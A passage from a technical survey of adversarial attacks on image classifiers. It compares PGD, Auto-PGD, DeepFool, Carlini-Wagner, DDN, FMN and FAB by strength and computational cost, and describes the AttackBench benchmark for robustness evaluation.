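| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from one gradient to seven lowered accuracy by about one point per extra gradient, and the next 13 lowered it by about a third of a point each. On MNIST, raising the number of gradients from 40 to 2,000 lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and took 50 times the computation. These figures date from 2017, but even in 2020, Croce and Hein's much larger AutoAttack ensemble lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only to 44.0%, less than two points below the 20-step result.

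More recent work also finds that the loss levels off early. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which used a step of ε/4, it levelled off before the 20-step limit at both budgets tested. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that its defence's robust accuracy drops only marginally between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, counted the steps the attack needed to succeed on each image. The median was three on an undefended ResNet-50 with a budget of 4/255. They also attacked 12 defended networks for up to 1,000 steps, and the median for the images on which the attack succeeded was two or three. A few steps are therefore probably enough on most images for a small classifier without adversarial training, although none of these networks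 was small by microcontroller standards.

Nearly all the computation in a long PGD run goes to images that the attack fails to defeat. One of the 12 networks, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, classified 8,969 of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD defeated 2,768 of those after 4.8 steps on average. The other 6,201 took 1,000 steps each, which made up 99.8% of the total. This total assumes that the attack stops on each image once it succeeds. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard PGD code in the Foolbox, CleverHans and ART libraries doesn't check for success between steps, which would increase the number of steps on this network by 44%.

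Doldo and colleagues also found a way to stop early on many of the survivors. PGD with a fixed step often falls into a loop on the boundary of the budget, like the pixel that alternates between 0 and 0.25. Each step depends only on the current image, so an attack that returns to an earlier image repeats the same sequence and can never succeed. They stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped at the first repeat. Robust accuracy was exactly the same as with the full 1,000 steps. The number of steps fell by 42% to 96% on ten of the networks, and by less than 2% on the other two, where loops seldom formed within the limit.

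Random restarts strengthen an attack less than extra steps do. Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a new random point whenever it entered a loop, up to a total of 500 steps. On seven networks, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the loop. On five of them, it also multiplied the number of steps spent on images that the network still classified correctly, by a factor of up to 14.

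Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. Their own networks fit the conjecture, but it does not cover networks on which the gradients of the loss have vanished.

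### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust when it stops making progress and to account for how many steps remain, neither of which fixed-step PGD does. The number of steps is its only setting. It starts with a large step, 2ε, to explore the allowed perturbations, then shortens the step later to refine what it has found.

The decisions come at fixed checkpoints, which grow closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the attack halves its step size if either of two conditions holds:

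- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then

After halving the step, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. A shorter step searches a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate. With eight checkpoints, the step can shrink from 2ε to ε/128, or from 16 levels to 1/16 of a level for a budget of 8 levels. Halving also breaks loops, so the pixel that alternated between 0 and 0.25 gets closer to its peak at 0.1 each time the step is halved.

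The update also uses momentum, but in a different form from MI-FGSM. Each move combines three-quarters of the projected gradient step with a quarter of the previous move.

With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the same 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. On average, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by only 0.84 points more than PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4.

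Doldo and colleagues dispute even that, reporting that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their evidence is doubtful. For the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, they measured a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.74% in 2020 with the same loss and budget. Their fixed-step result, 62.01%, is close to Croce and Hein's figure. The most likely explanation seems to be a fault in their Auto-PGD runs.

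### When cross-entropy gradients vanish

Changing the loss turned out to matter more than adapting the step. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. Taking the sign compensates for a small gradient, but not for one that the computer has rounded to exactly zero.

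Multiplying all the network's logits by 200 doesn't change its prediction on any image. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4, 3 and 0, it lowers the probability of dog to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number to represent. The computed cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point and the network looks perfectly robust.

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

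DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

The numerator of the loss is the margin. Multiplying every logit by 200 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss for the cat photograph stays at −1/4 and its gradient doesn't shrink. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make it equal to the margin on any correctly classified image, and the loss would then be a constant −1 with zero gradient.

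One CIFAR-10 defence in their tests had this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%. With the DLR loss, robust accuracy fell to 44.50%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made PGD effective, which confirms that the scale of the logits caused the problem.

The averages over all 43 networks separate the effect of the loss from that of the step schedule:

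| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin, with its sign reversed | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed step size lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The plain margin loss did almost as well as DLR on average, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

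The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it is undefined for a two-class network such as the person detector in MLPerf Tiny. An evaluator would have to use the margin instead. Its gradient doesn't vanish when the softmax saturates, so it avoids the failure described here.

### Reusing layers between steps

Evaluators with limited computation normally run fewer steps. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, instead tried to reduce the computation each step requires. By their count, PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes about 40 to 200 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

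Their method relies on the network's activations changing little from one step to the next. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the change at each layer relative to the size of the activations. In a normally trained network, the change at the 17th layer fell from 47% to about 10% within five steps, and at the first layer from 1.2% to 0.7%. In an adversarially trained network, the change at the 17th layer fell from 9.1% to 0.6%.

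Their attack, Spiking-PGD, keeps every layer's input and output from the previous step. Before running a layer, it computes

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖ / ‖a_t‖

where a_t is the layer's current input. If the result is at or above a threshold ρ, the attack runs the layer as usual. If it is below, the attack reuses the stored output.

Reusing a layer's stored output breaks the backward pass, because automatic differentiation treats that output as a constant and returns a gradient of zero. Hou and colleagues instead take the gradient at the stored output and propagate it back through the layer's weights manually. This restores the attack's strength, especially at low budgets, but every layer still needs a backward computation.

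Skipping can also spread. If the first layer reuses its output, the second layer's input hasn't changed, so that layer reuses its output too, and so on up to the logits, and from then on the attack follows an old gradient.

Hou and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-18 using equal amounts of computation, measured as a percentage of 20 full steps, so a ten-step attack counts as 50%. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Spiking-PGD reduced the network's accuracy more than PGD, iterative FGSM or MI-FGSM at every level of computation, and the gap was widest at the lowest levels. MI-FGSM was the best of the three older attacks but weakened sharply with only a few steps. Spiking-PGD saved more computation at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, since smaller perturbations change the activations less.

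They then used Spiking-PGD to generate the examples for adversarial training. In most runs the threshold started at 0.1 and fell to zero over 200 epochs, at a rate set by a parameter λ, but in others it stayed fixed.

| Attack used in training | Share of full computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.09% | 48.88% |
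| Spiking-PGD, ρ fixed at 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.52% | 48.78% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
| Spiking-PGD, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.25% | 43.66% |
| Spiking-PGD, ρ fixed at 0.05 | 14.3% | 86.48% | 37.59% |

Hou and colleagues claim that training with λ = 2 nearly matched PGD while using under 30% of the computation, but their table lists 44.1% for that run. The λ = 1 run did use under 30%, but its robust accuracy was 5.1 points lower than PGD's and its clean accuracy was 5.1 points higher. They also report the sum of the two accuracies, which hides the loss of robustness because it is almost identical for the λ = 1 run and PGD (128.91 and 128.93). The figures do support a claim of equal robust accuracy at about 45% of the computation.

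Even that depends on a well-chosen threshold. Raising the fixed ρ from 0.025 to 0.03 lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points, and raising it to 0.035 increased computation from 32% to 52%. The 14.3% in the last row equals one-seventh, the share expected if a seven-step attack ran every layer once and then reused everything. If that happened, the network was effectively training against a single gradient.

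### Operations saved and time saved

Hou and colleagues give no running times, and the attack probably saves less time than it saves operations. They measure the share of full layer operations that the attack carries out. If this covers only the forward pass, as the mechanism suggests, a run at 45% still does all of the backward computation. If the two passes require about the same amount of computation, that run would do about 73% of the total work, and no threshold could reduce the total by more than half.

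The test for reuse also requires about two multiply-accumulates per input value, one for each of the two norms. This is negligible for an ordinary 3×3 convolution with 64 output channels, which uses 576 per value. But a 3×3 depthwise convolution, the kind in MobileNets, uses only nine, so the test adds more than a fifth to the layer's computation.

The program must also wait for the test result before running or skipping the layer. Doldo and colleagues met a similar delay with their loop detector. Their simplest fingerprint was too slow because each perturbation had to be moved from the GPU to the CPU, so they computed most of the fingerprint on the GPU instead.

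Unlike Hou and colleagues, they timed their method. On WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, it cut the number of steps by 96.2% and the running time by 96.1%. On the smaller ResNet-18, it cut steps by 96.4% but time by only 93.2%, so each remaining step took about 1.9 times as long as before. Part of that may come from graphics processors working less efficiently as images drop out of a batch. But fixed bookkeeping also takes up a larger share of the running time when the network is fast, so the gap between steps saved and time saved may be wider on ResNet-8, which is far smaller than ResNet-18.

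## Minimum-norm and optimisation-based attacks

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, whereas PGD tries to maximise the loss within its perturbation budget, so it keeps raising the loss even after the classifier has made a mistake.

### The nearest error and the worst error

These two targets can be far apart, as they are in the two-input model on which FGSM failed. Its margin is 0.5 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₁x₂, and the attack starts at the origin. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the worst error is at (1, −1), where the margin is −1.4. The nearest error is at about (0.39, −0.39), where the margin is just below zero.

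A fixed-budget attack is the right test for a claim such as "robust at 8/255". A minimum-norm attack estimates the distance to the nearest error, which also distinguishes an image that would be misclassified at 9/255 from one that would be classified correctly up to 30/255. The distance it finds is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find a smaller perturbation.

One run of a minimum-norm attack covers every perturbation budget, which can save a lot of time. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared run times on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to test five budgets, while their minimum-norm attack, FAB, took 12,093 seconds with the same number of restarts. Croce and Hein acknowledge that the PGD figure is somewhat inflated, because an image misclassified at one budget need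 not be tested at larger ones.

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, which is harder to find than the most damaging perturbation within a fixed budget. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty to the constraint that the image must stay misclassified. A simple projection can keep a fixed-budget attack within its budget and the pixel range, but no simple projection puts an image on the far side of a network's decision boundary.

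### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a case with an exact answer. If the margin is linear, g(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 change that reaches the boundary runs perpendicular to it:

δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the earlier linear example, with w = (3, −4) and a margin of 1, DeepFool gives the step (−0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2. A gradient step of fixed size has the same direction, but DeepFool also computes the step length.

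A deep network has curved boundaries and usually more than two classes, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. For each rival class, compute the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to that rival's boundary.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary, using the linear formula.
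4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise start again from the new point.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the image clearly across.

The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, the cat photograph has logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 0 for ship. If the gradient of the cat-dog gap has length 2 and that of the cat-ship gap has length 10, the estimated distance is 0.5 to the dog boundary and 0.4 to the ship boundary, so DeepFool steps towards ship.

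DeepFool takes little compute because it needs few steps, usually fewer than three in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. With ten classes, each step takes one forward pass and nine backward passes, so three steps take about as many passes as 15 steps of PGD. With two classes, each step needs only one backward pass, so three steps take six passes in total. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. found that DeepFool took between four and ten times as long as FGSM.

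They also report L2 changes 3.5 to 25 times smaller than FGSM's, but the comparison put FGSM at a disadvantage. It used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the classifier on 90% of them, so most images were changed more than necessary. FGSM's sign step also suits the L-infinity norm, and when they measured in that norm on CIFAR-10, their changes were only two to three times smaller.

DeepFool often misses the smallest successful change, as it does on the two-input model. Its first step goes from the origin to (0.495, 0.050), where the margin is 0.02. The second goes to (0.517, 0.040), where the margin is just below zero, and the attack stops. This change has length 0.519, but the shortest successful one, about (0.451, −0.139), has length 0.472. DeepFool's change is therefore 10% too long, or 12% after the final stretch.

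The first step caused the excess by raising x₂, since the slope at the origin pointed that way. The second step was too short to undo this. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated boundary, but the algorithm doesn't take the original image into account when choosing later steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors acknowledge that the method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

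DeepFool overestimates the perturbation needed to fool some networks more than others. On a small undefended CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues measured a mean perturbation length of 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for their own attack. On a much larger undefended network, the figures were 0.51 and 0.14. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, they were 4.96 and 1.84, so an evaluator who relied on DeepFool would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

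### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the requirement that the classifier be wrong into a penalty. Their original attack aims at a chosen wrong class. The version that accepts any error solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin(x + δ), −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second lowers the margin, with the constant c setting their relative weight. The confidence parameter κ is usually zero, so the second term stops falling once the margin reaches zero. Moving the input further into the wrong class then only makes the perturbation larger.

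In the linear example, a move of length t in the best direction leaves a margin of 1 − 5t. Up to the boundary at t = 0.2, the objective is therefore t² + c(1 − 5t), which is lowest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack fails because it settles at t = 0.1, where the margin is still 0.5. It reaches the boundary when c is at least 0.08.

On a real network, setting c too high also does harm. The early steps then reduce the penalty without regard to distance, and the attack can end up at a more distant part of the boundary. The best value of c also varies widely between images. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, which differ by a factor of about 65,000.

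The attack therefore runs a binary search over c for each image. It raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success, and every trial is a complete optimisation. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest successful c gave a result within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

To keep pixel values valid, the attack doesn't optimise δ directly. It introduces a new variable w for each pixel value and sets

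x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w, which keeps the pixel value between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. Clipping pixels to this range after each step instead can disturb optimisers that carry momentum, such as Adam, which Carlini and Wagner chose because it converged fastest. In their tests, though, clipping did about as well as the tanh variable when they used their best penalty.

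The choice of penalty affects how small a change the attack finds. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST, including cross-entropy and the logit gap, which they adopted. For random target classes, both succeeded on every image, but the changes found with cross-entropy were 25% longer on average (4.35 against 3.47). They attribute this to the size of the cross-entropy gradient, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near a clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single penalty weight c suits the whole search.

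Three penalties built on softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44 to 55% of the images. For the hardest target classes, one of them had a shorter mean perturbation length than the logit gap (3.55 against 6.03), but it succeeded only 24% of the time, presumably on the easier images. Mean lengths over successful attacks are therefore misleading unless the success rates match. A median that counts each failure as a very large distance avoids this problem.

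Carlini and Wagner modified their attack for the L-infinity norm, because penalising only the largest entry of δ leaves the others free to grow. They instead penalised every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. In this norm, the attack had almost no advantage over simpler ones. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class, it needed a larger average perturbation (0.0092) than iterative FGSM with a search over ε (0.0078).

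### Counting the passes

To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 search steps over c with 10,000 iterations each, which takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes per image. Rony and colleagues give the original attack settings as nine search steps of 10,000 iterations, and they stopped a trial early when it no longer improved. The table converts these counts into arithmetic operations on ResNet-8.

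| Attack | Gradients per image | Multiply-accumulates on ResNet-8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 25 million |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 500 million |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000, early stopping | 36,009 (CIFAR-10 average) | 0.9 trillion |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000, in full | 90,000 | 2.3 trillion |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000, in full | 200,000 | 5.0 trillion |

The largest setting takes 10,000 times the computation of 20-step PGD and 200 times what Cinà and colleagues allow any attack in their benchmark. Much of this computation is probably unnecessary, since Carlini and Wagner found that 92% of the time, Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations.

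Carlini and Wagner argued that speed hardly matters to an attacker, because no attack took more than a few minutes per image. It matters more to an evaluator testing many images. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to run Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 ImageNet images.

### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, while defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size. It trains the first with its logits divided by a constant, typically 100, then trains the second on the first one's output probabilities with the same division. The second network is then deployed without the division. The defence's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

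Dividing the logits by a temperature during defensive distillation makes the network learn much larger logits. The absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. The softmax then saturates and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the same failure that later made PGD's results misleading. In an earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images.

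Carlini and Wagner's attack uses logits, so it worked on distilled networks without modification. It succeeded on every image in all three norms they tested. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection, which fits the MNIST results better than those on CIFAR-10. For random target classes, the mean L2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST but nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60. Even so, a change of 0.60 spread evenly over a 32×32 image is fewer than three levels out of 255 per pixel value.

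### DDN: one budget that moves

Rony and colleagues removed the search over c altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), works like PGD with an L2 budget that changes at every step. One iteration runs as follows:

δ ← δ + α · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current image fools the classifier, otherwise (1 + γ)ε

x_adv = x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

L is the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient sets the direction of the perturbation, which grows or shrinks depending only on the classifier's prediction. In the experiments, ε started at 1, γ was 0.05, and the step size α fell from 1 to 0.01 over 100, 300 or 1,000 steps.

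On the linear model, the attack has the right direction from the start, so it only has to find the length. The clean image doesn't fool the classifier, so ε first rises to 1.05. It then shrinks by 5% a step and falls below the true minimum of 0.2 after 33 reductions. From there it alternates between growing and shrinking by 5%. Each pair of steps lowers ε by 0.25%, because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. After six pairs, the attack has found a successful change of length 0.2004.

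Rony and colleagues tested it on undefended networks, using Carlini and Wagner's small architectures for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table gives median L2 distances, with failures counted as very large distances.

| Attack | Gradients per image, CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 36,009 | 1.41 | 0.145 | 0.398 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps, fixed c | 91 | 1.64 | 0.162 | 0.959 |
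| DeepFool | 25 | 2.29 | 0.150 | 0.266 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.45 | 0.133 | 0.323 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.43 | 0.132 | 0.319 |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini-Wagner result on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 reduced the median perturbation norm by only about 1%. The attack on 1,000 ImageNet images took under ten minutes. DeepFool had the lowest median norm on ImageNet but failed on 1.5% of the images.

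These comparisons may depend on how the baseline attacks were implemented. Carlini and Wagner's paper gives a mean perturbation length of 0.32 on Inception v3, while Rony and colleagues got 0.47 from their port of the attack and 0.36 from DDN. The images differed, but part of DDN's lead may come from a weak port. The earlier comparison with DeepFool has the same problem. Carlini and Wagner used their own version of DeepFool and reported that its perturbations on CIFAR-10 were five times as long as those from their attack. Rony and colleagues used the same architecture with the Foolbox version of DeepFool and found a difference of 16%.

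No single attack was best on every image. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, with an L2 budget of 1.5, robust accuracy was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under DDN. Using the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each image lowered robust accuracy to 67.3%.

### FMN: estimating the budget

DDN works only in the L2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other norms, including L-infinity, with an attack called FMN. Until it has fooled the classifier for the first time, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary from the margin and its gradient:

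ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖∇margin‖

The norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the perturbation. For L2 perturbations it is the Euclidean length, and for L-infinity perturbations it is the sum of absolute values. On the linear model, the first estimates are therefore 1/5 in L2 and 1/7 in L-infinity. Both are exact, whereas DDN shrank its initial guess over 33 steps.

After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the current image fools the classifier and by 1 + γ when it doesn't, and never lets ε exceed the best distance so far after a success. It then moves the perturbation and projects it:

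δ ← Π(δ − α · ∇margin / ‖∇margin‖₂)

Here Π shrinks the perturbation to size ε only if it is larger, and clips the pixels. DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly ε, which hampers exploration in other norms. FMN also reduces γ during the run, so the oscillation around the boundary dies down. Implementations differ in how they initialise ε. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes an infinite initial ε, so that the first steps can move freely.

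Pintor and colleagues ran FMN for 1,000 steps, although it rarely needed more than 100 to come within 10% of its final result. They compared median L2 lengths after 1,000 forward passes. The table shows the results when each attack used one setting for all images.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner | FAB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 5.15 | 1.59 | 2.01 | 1.42 |
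| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

These figures compare attacks on a limited budget. They are weak evidence of how the full Carlini-Wagner attack performs, because the attack ran here with nine searches of only 250 iterations each. Neither DDN nor FMN is clearly better in L2. Pintor and colleagues also report smaller values from tuning each attack separately for every image, but those values are the best of 10 to 16 runs, so they took 10 to 16 times the computation.

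FMN also matched or exceeded PGD's success rate in every norm under a fixed budget, the setting PGD is designed for. The comparison used two ImageNet networks and gave each attack 1,000 passes. In L2 against ResNet-18, for instance, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%.

### FAB: a pull towards the original

Croce and Hein kept DeepFool's linear boundaries and added the reference to the original image that DeepFool lacks. At each step, their Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack estimates the nearest boundary from the current point x_t. It then computes two shortest moves onto that boundary, δ_t from the current point and δ₀ from the original image x, and blends the results:

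x_{t+1} = (1 − a)(x_t + η · δ_t) + a(x + η · δ₀)

The weight a is ‖δ_t‖ / (‖δ_t‖ + ‖δ₀‖), capped at 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 tests, and η = 1.05 moves the point slightly past the boundary. Whenever the classifier misclassifies the new point, FAB records it and restarts the search a tenth of the way back towards the original. At the end, FAB uses three forward passes to refine the best point along the line between it and the original.

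DeepFool's final point on the two-input model, (0.517, 0.040), shows why the blend helps. If the boundary is estimated at that point, the shortest move to it from the origin ends at about (0.420, −0.183). This is much nearer to the true minimum at (0.451, −0.139), and x₂ has the correct sign. Even a small weight on this new point pulls the attack towards the minimum, and repeated steps back allow the attack to reach it.

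Croce and Hein ran FAB for 100 iterations, each with two forward passes and one backward pass, and used up to 100 restarts. The backward pass takes more computation than usual because it has to produce a gradient for every class, so for datasets with many classes they offer a version that considers one rival class at a time. On a CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues measured 84 milliseconds per query for FAB and about 25 for Carlini-Wagner, DDN and FMN.

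The comparison of FAB with Carlini-Wagner gave Carlini-Wagner 40 search steps of 10,000 iterations each. The two attacks' mean L2 perturbation sizes were within 5% of each other on five of six networks. On the sixth, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Carlini-Wagner's mean was 57% larger. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 1,209 seconds with ten restarts and Carlini-Wagner took 3,691, but FAB was slower than Carlini-Wagner with 100 restarts.

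Most of FAB's average lead over Carlini-Wagner comes from the one MNIST network. Across all six networks and five budgets, ten-restart FAB left an average L2 robust accuracy of 36.4%, compared with 45.1% for Carlini-Wagner. Without the MNIST network, the averages are 40.0% and 40.9%.

FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. One CIFAR-10 defence classified 90.2% of images correctly under PGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.3% under FAB. Croce and Hein later added FAB to their AutoAttack ensemble.

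### Examples that only just succeed

A successful minimum-norm attack leaves the image just across the decision boundary, with a margin close to zero, so even a small later change can push it back. The most common such change is rounding, which occurs because the attack computes real-valued pixels but image files store integer values.

Rounding changes each pixel value by up to half a level. If the errors are random, their total L2 length in a 32×32 colour image is about 0.063, nearly half of DDN's median perturbation of 0.13 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Most of that error is in directions that hardly affect the margin. The component along the gradient is about 0.001, which can still move an adversarial example back across the boundary if less than 1% of the perturbation's length lies beyond it.

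Rounding pixels to whole levels may remove smaller perturbations completely. Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet test used an L-infinity budget of 0.0004, about a tenth of one level for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so rounding would restore the original image.

Carlini and Wagner rounded pixel values to integers before counting an example as a success. When rounding made an example fail, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this never failed. Rony and colleagues rounded the image at every step of DDN, so the attack keeps only changes that remain after rounding. Both methods assume that the attacker can query the target model. Converting a network to 8-bit integers also shifts its decision boundaries slightly, so a minimum-norm example computed on the full-precision version may fail on the 8-bit version.

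Transfer to a separately trained network is harder, because that network's decision boundaries can differ much more. The confidence parameter κ addresses this by requiring a margin of −κ on the surrogate. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and transferred examples from one to the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one needed κ = 40.

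The extra confidence requires a larger change to the image. In the linear example, the perturbation has length (1 + κ)/5, so κ = 0.1 lengthens it from 0.20 to 0.22 and κ = 1 doubles it to 0.40. The right κ also depends on the scale of the surrogate's logits. If the logits are all 100 times larger, κ must be 100 times larger to require the same change.

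## Ranking attacks at an equal computing budget

Published comparisons of attacks often disagree, as the results for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner show. Researchers who propose a new attack usually run the comparison themselves, so they also choose the networks, code and running time for the competing attacks. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to run many attacks under the same rules, including the same cap on forward and backward passes.

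### Why published comparisons disagree

Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report the success rate at one ε, such as 8/255, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report the mean or median distance. These measures can favour different attacks. Suppose that a network classifies five images correctly and that two attacks find the following smallest successful perturbations, in pixel levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
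|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Attack B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

At a budget of 4 levels, A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on none. At 6 levels, A still succeeds on 40%, but B succeeds on 80%. B also has the better median, at 5 levels against 8. An accurate table could therefore show either attack as the stronger one, depending on which measure it reports.

Attacks also use different amounts of computation at the same number of iterations, and an implementation can add passes that the algorithm doesn't need. Cinà and colleagues found implementations of FAB and Carlini-Wagner that compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes, but one pass on the difference of the logits gives the same result.

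### How AttackBench runs an attack

The benchmark covers 20 attacks. Cinà and colleagues collected implementations from six public libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust), along with the original authors' code where they could get it. They tested 102 implementations, counting each one once for every norm it supports. Of these, 42 were for L2 and 33 for L-infinity. There were 21 for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, and six for L0, which counts how many values change.

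They ran all 102 implementations on the CIFAR-10 test set against five networks. One was an undefended WideResNet-28-10. Of the other four, one used a certified defence (which can prove that some inputs are safe), two used different kinds of adversarial training, and one used a defence that obfuscates gradients. On ImageNet they used 5,000 images to attack an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks, leaving out some implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. Multiplying their counts for each norm gives 650 experiments, but the paper reports 815.

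Every attack ran with its library's default settings under the cap of 2,000 passes per image. The code that counted the passes also saved the smallest successful perturbation the attack found. Many implementations return only the last image they reach, so running the same library directly may give worse results than the benchmark's.

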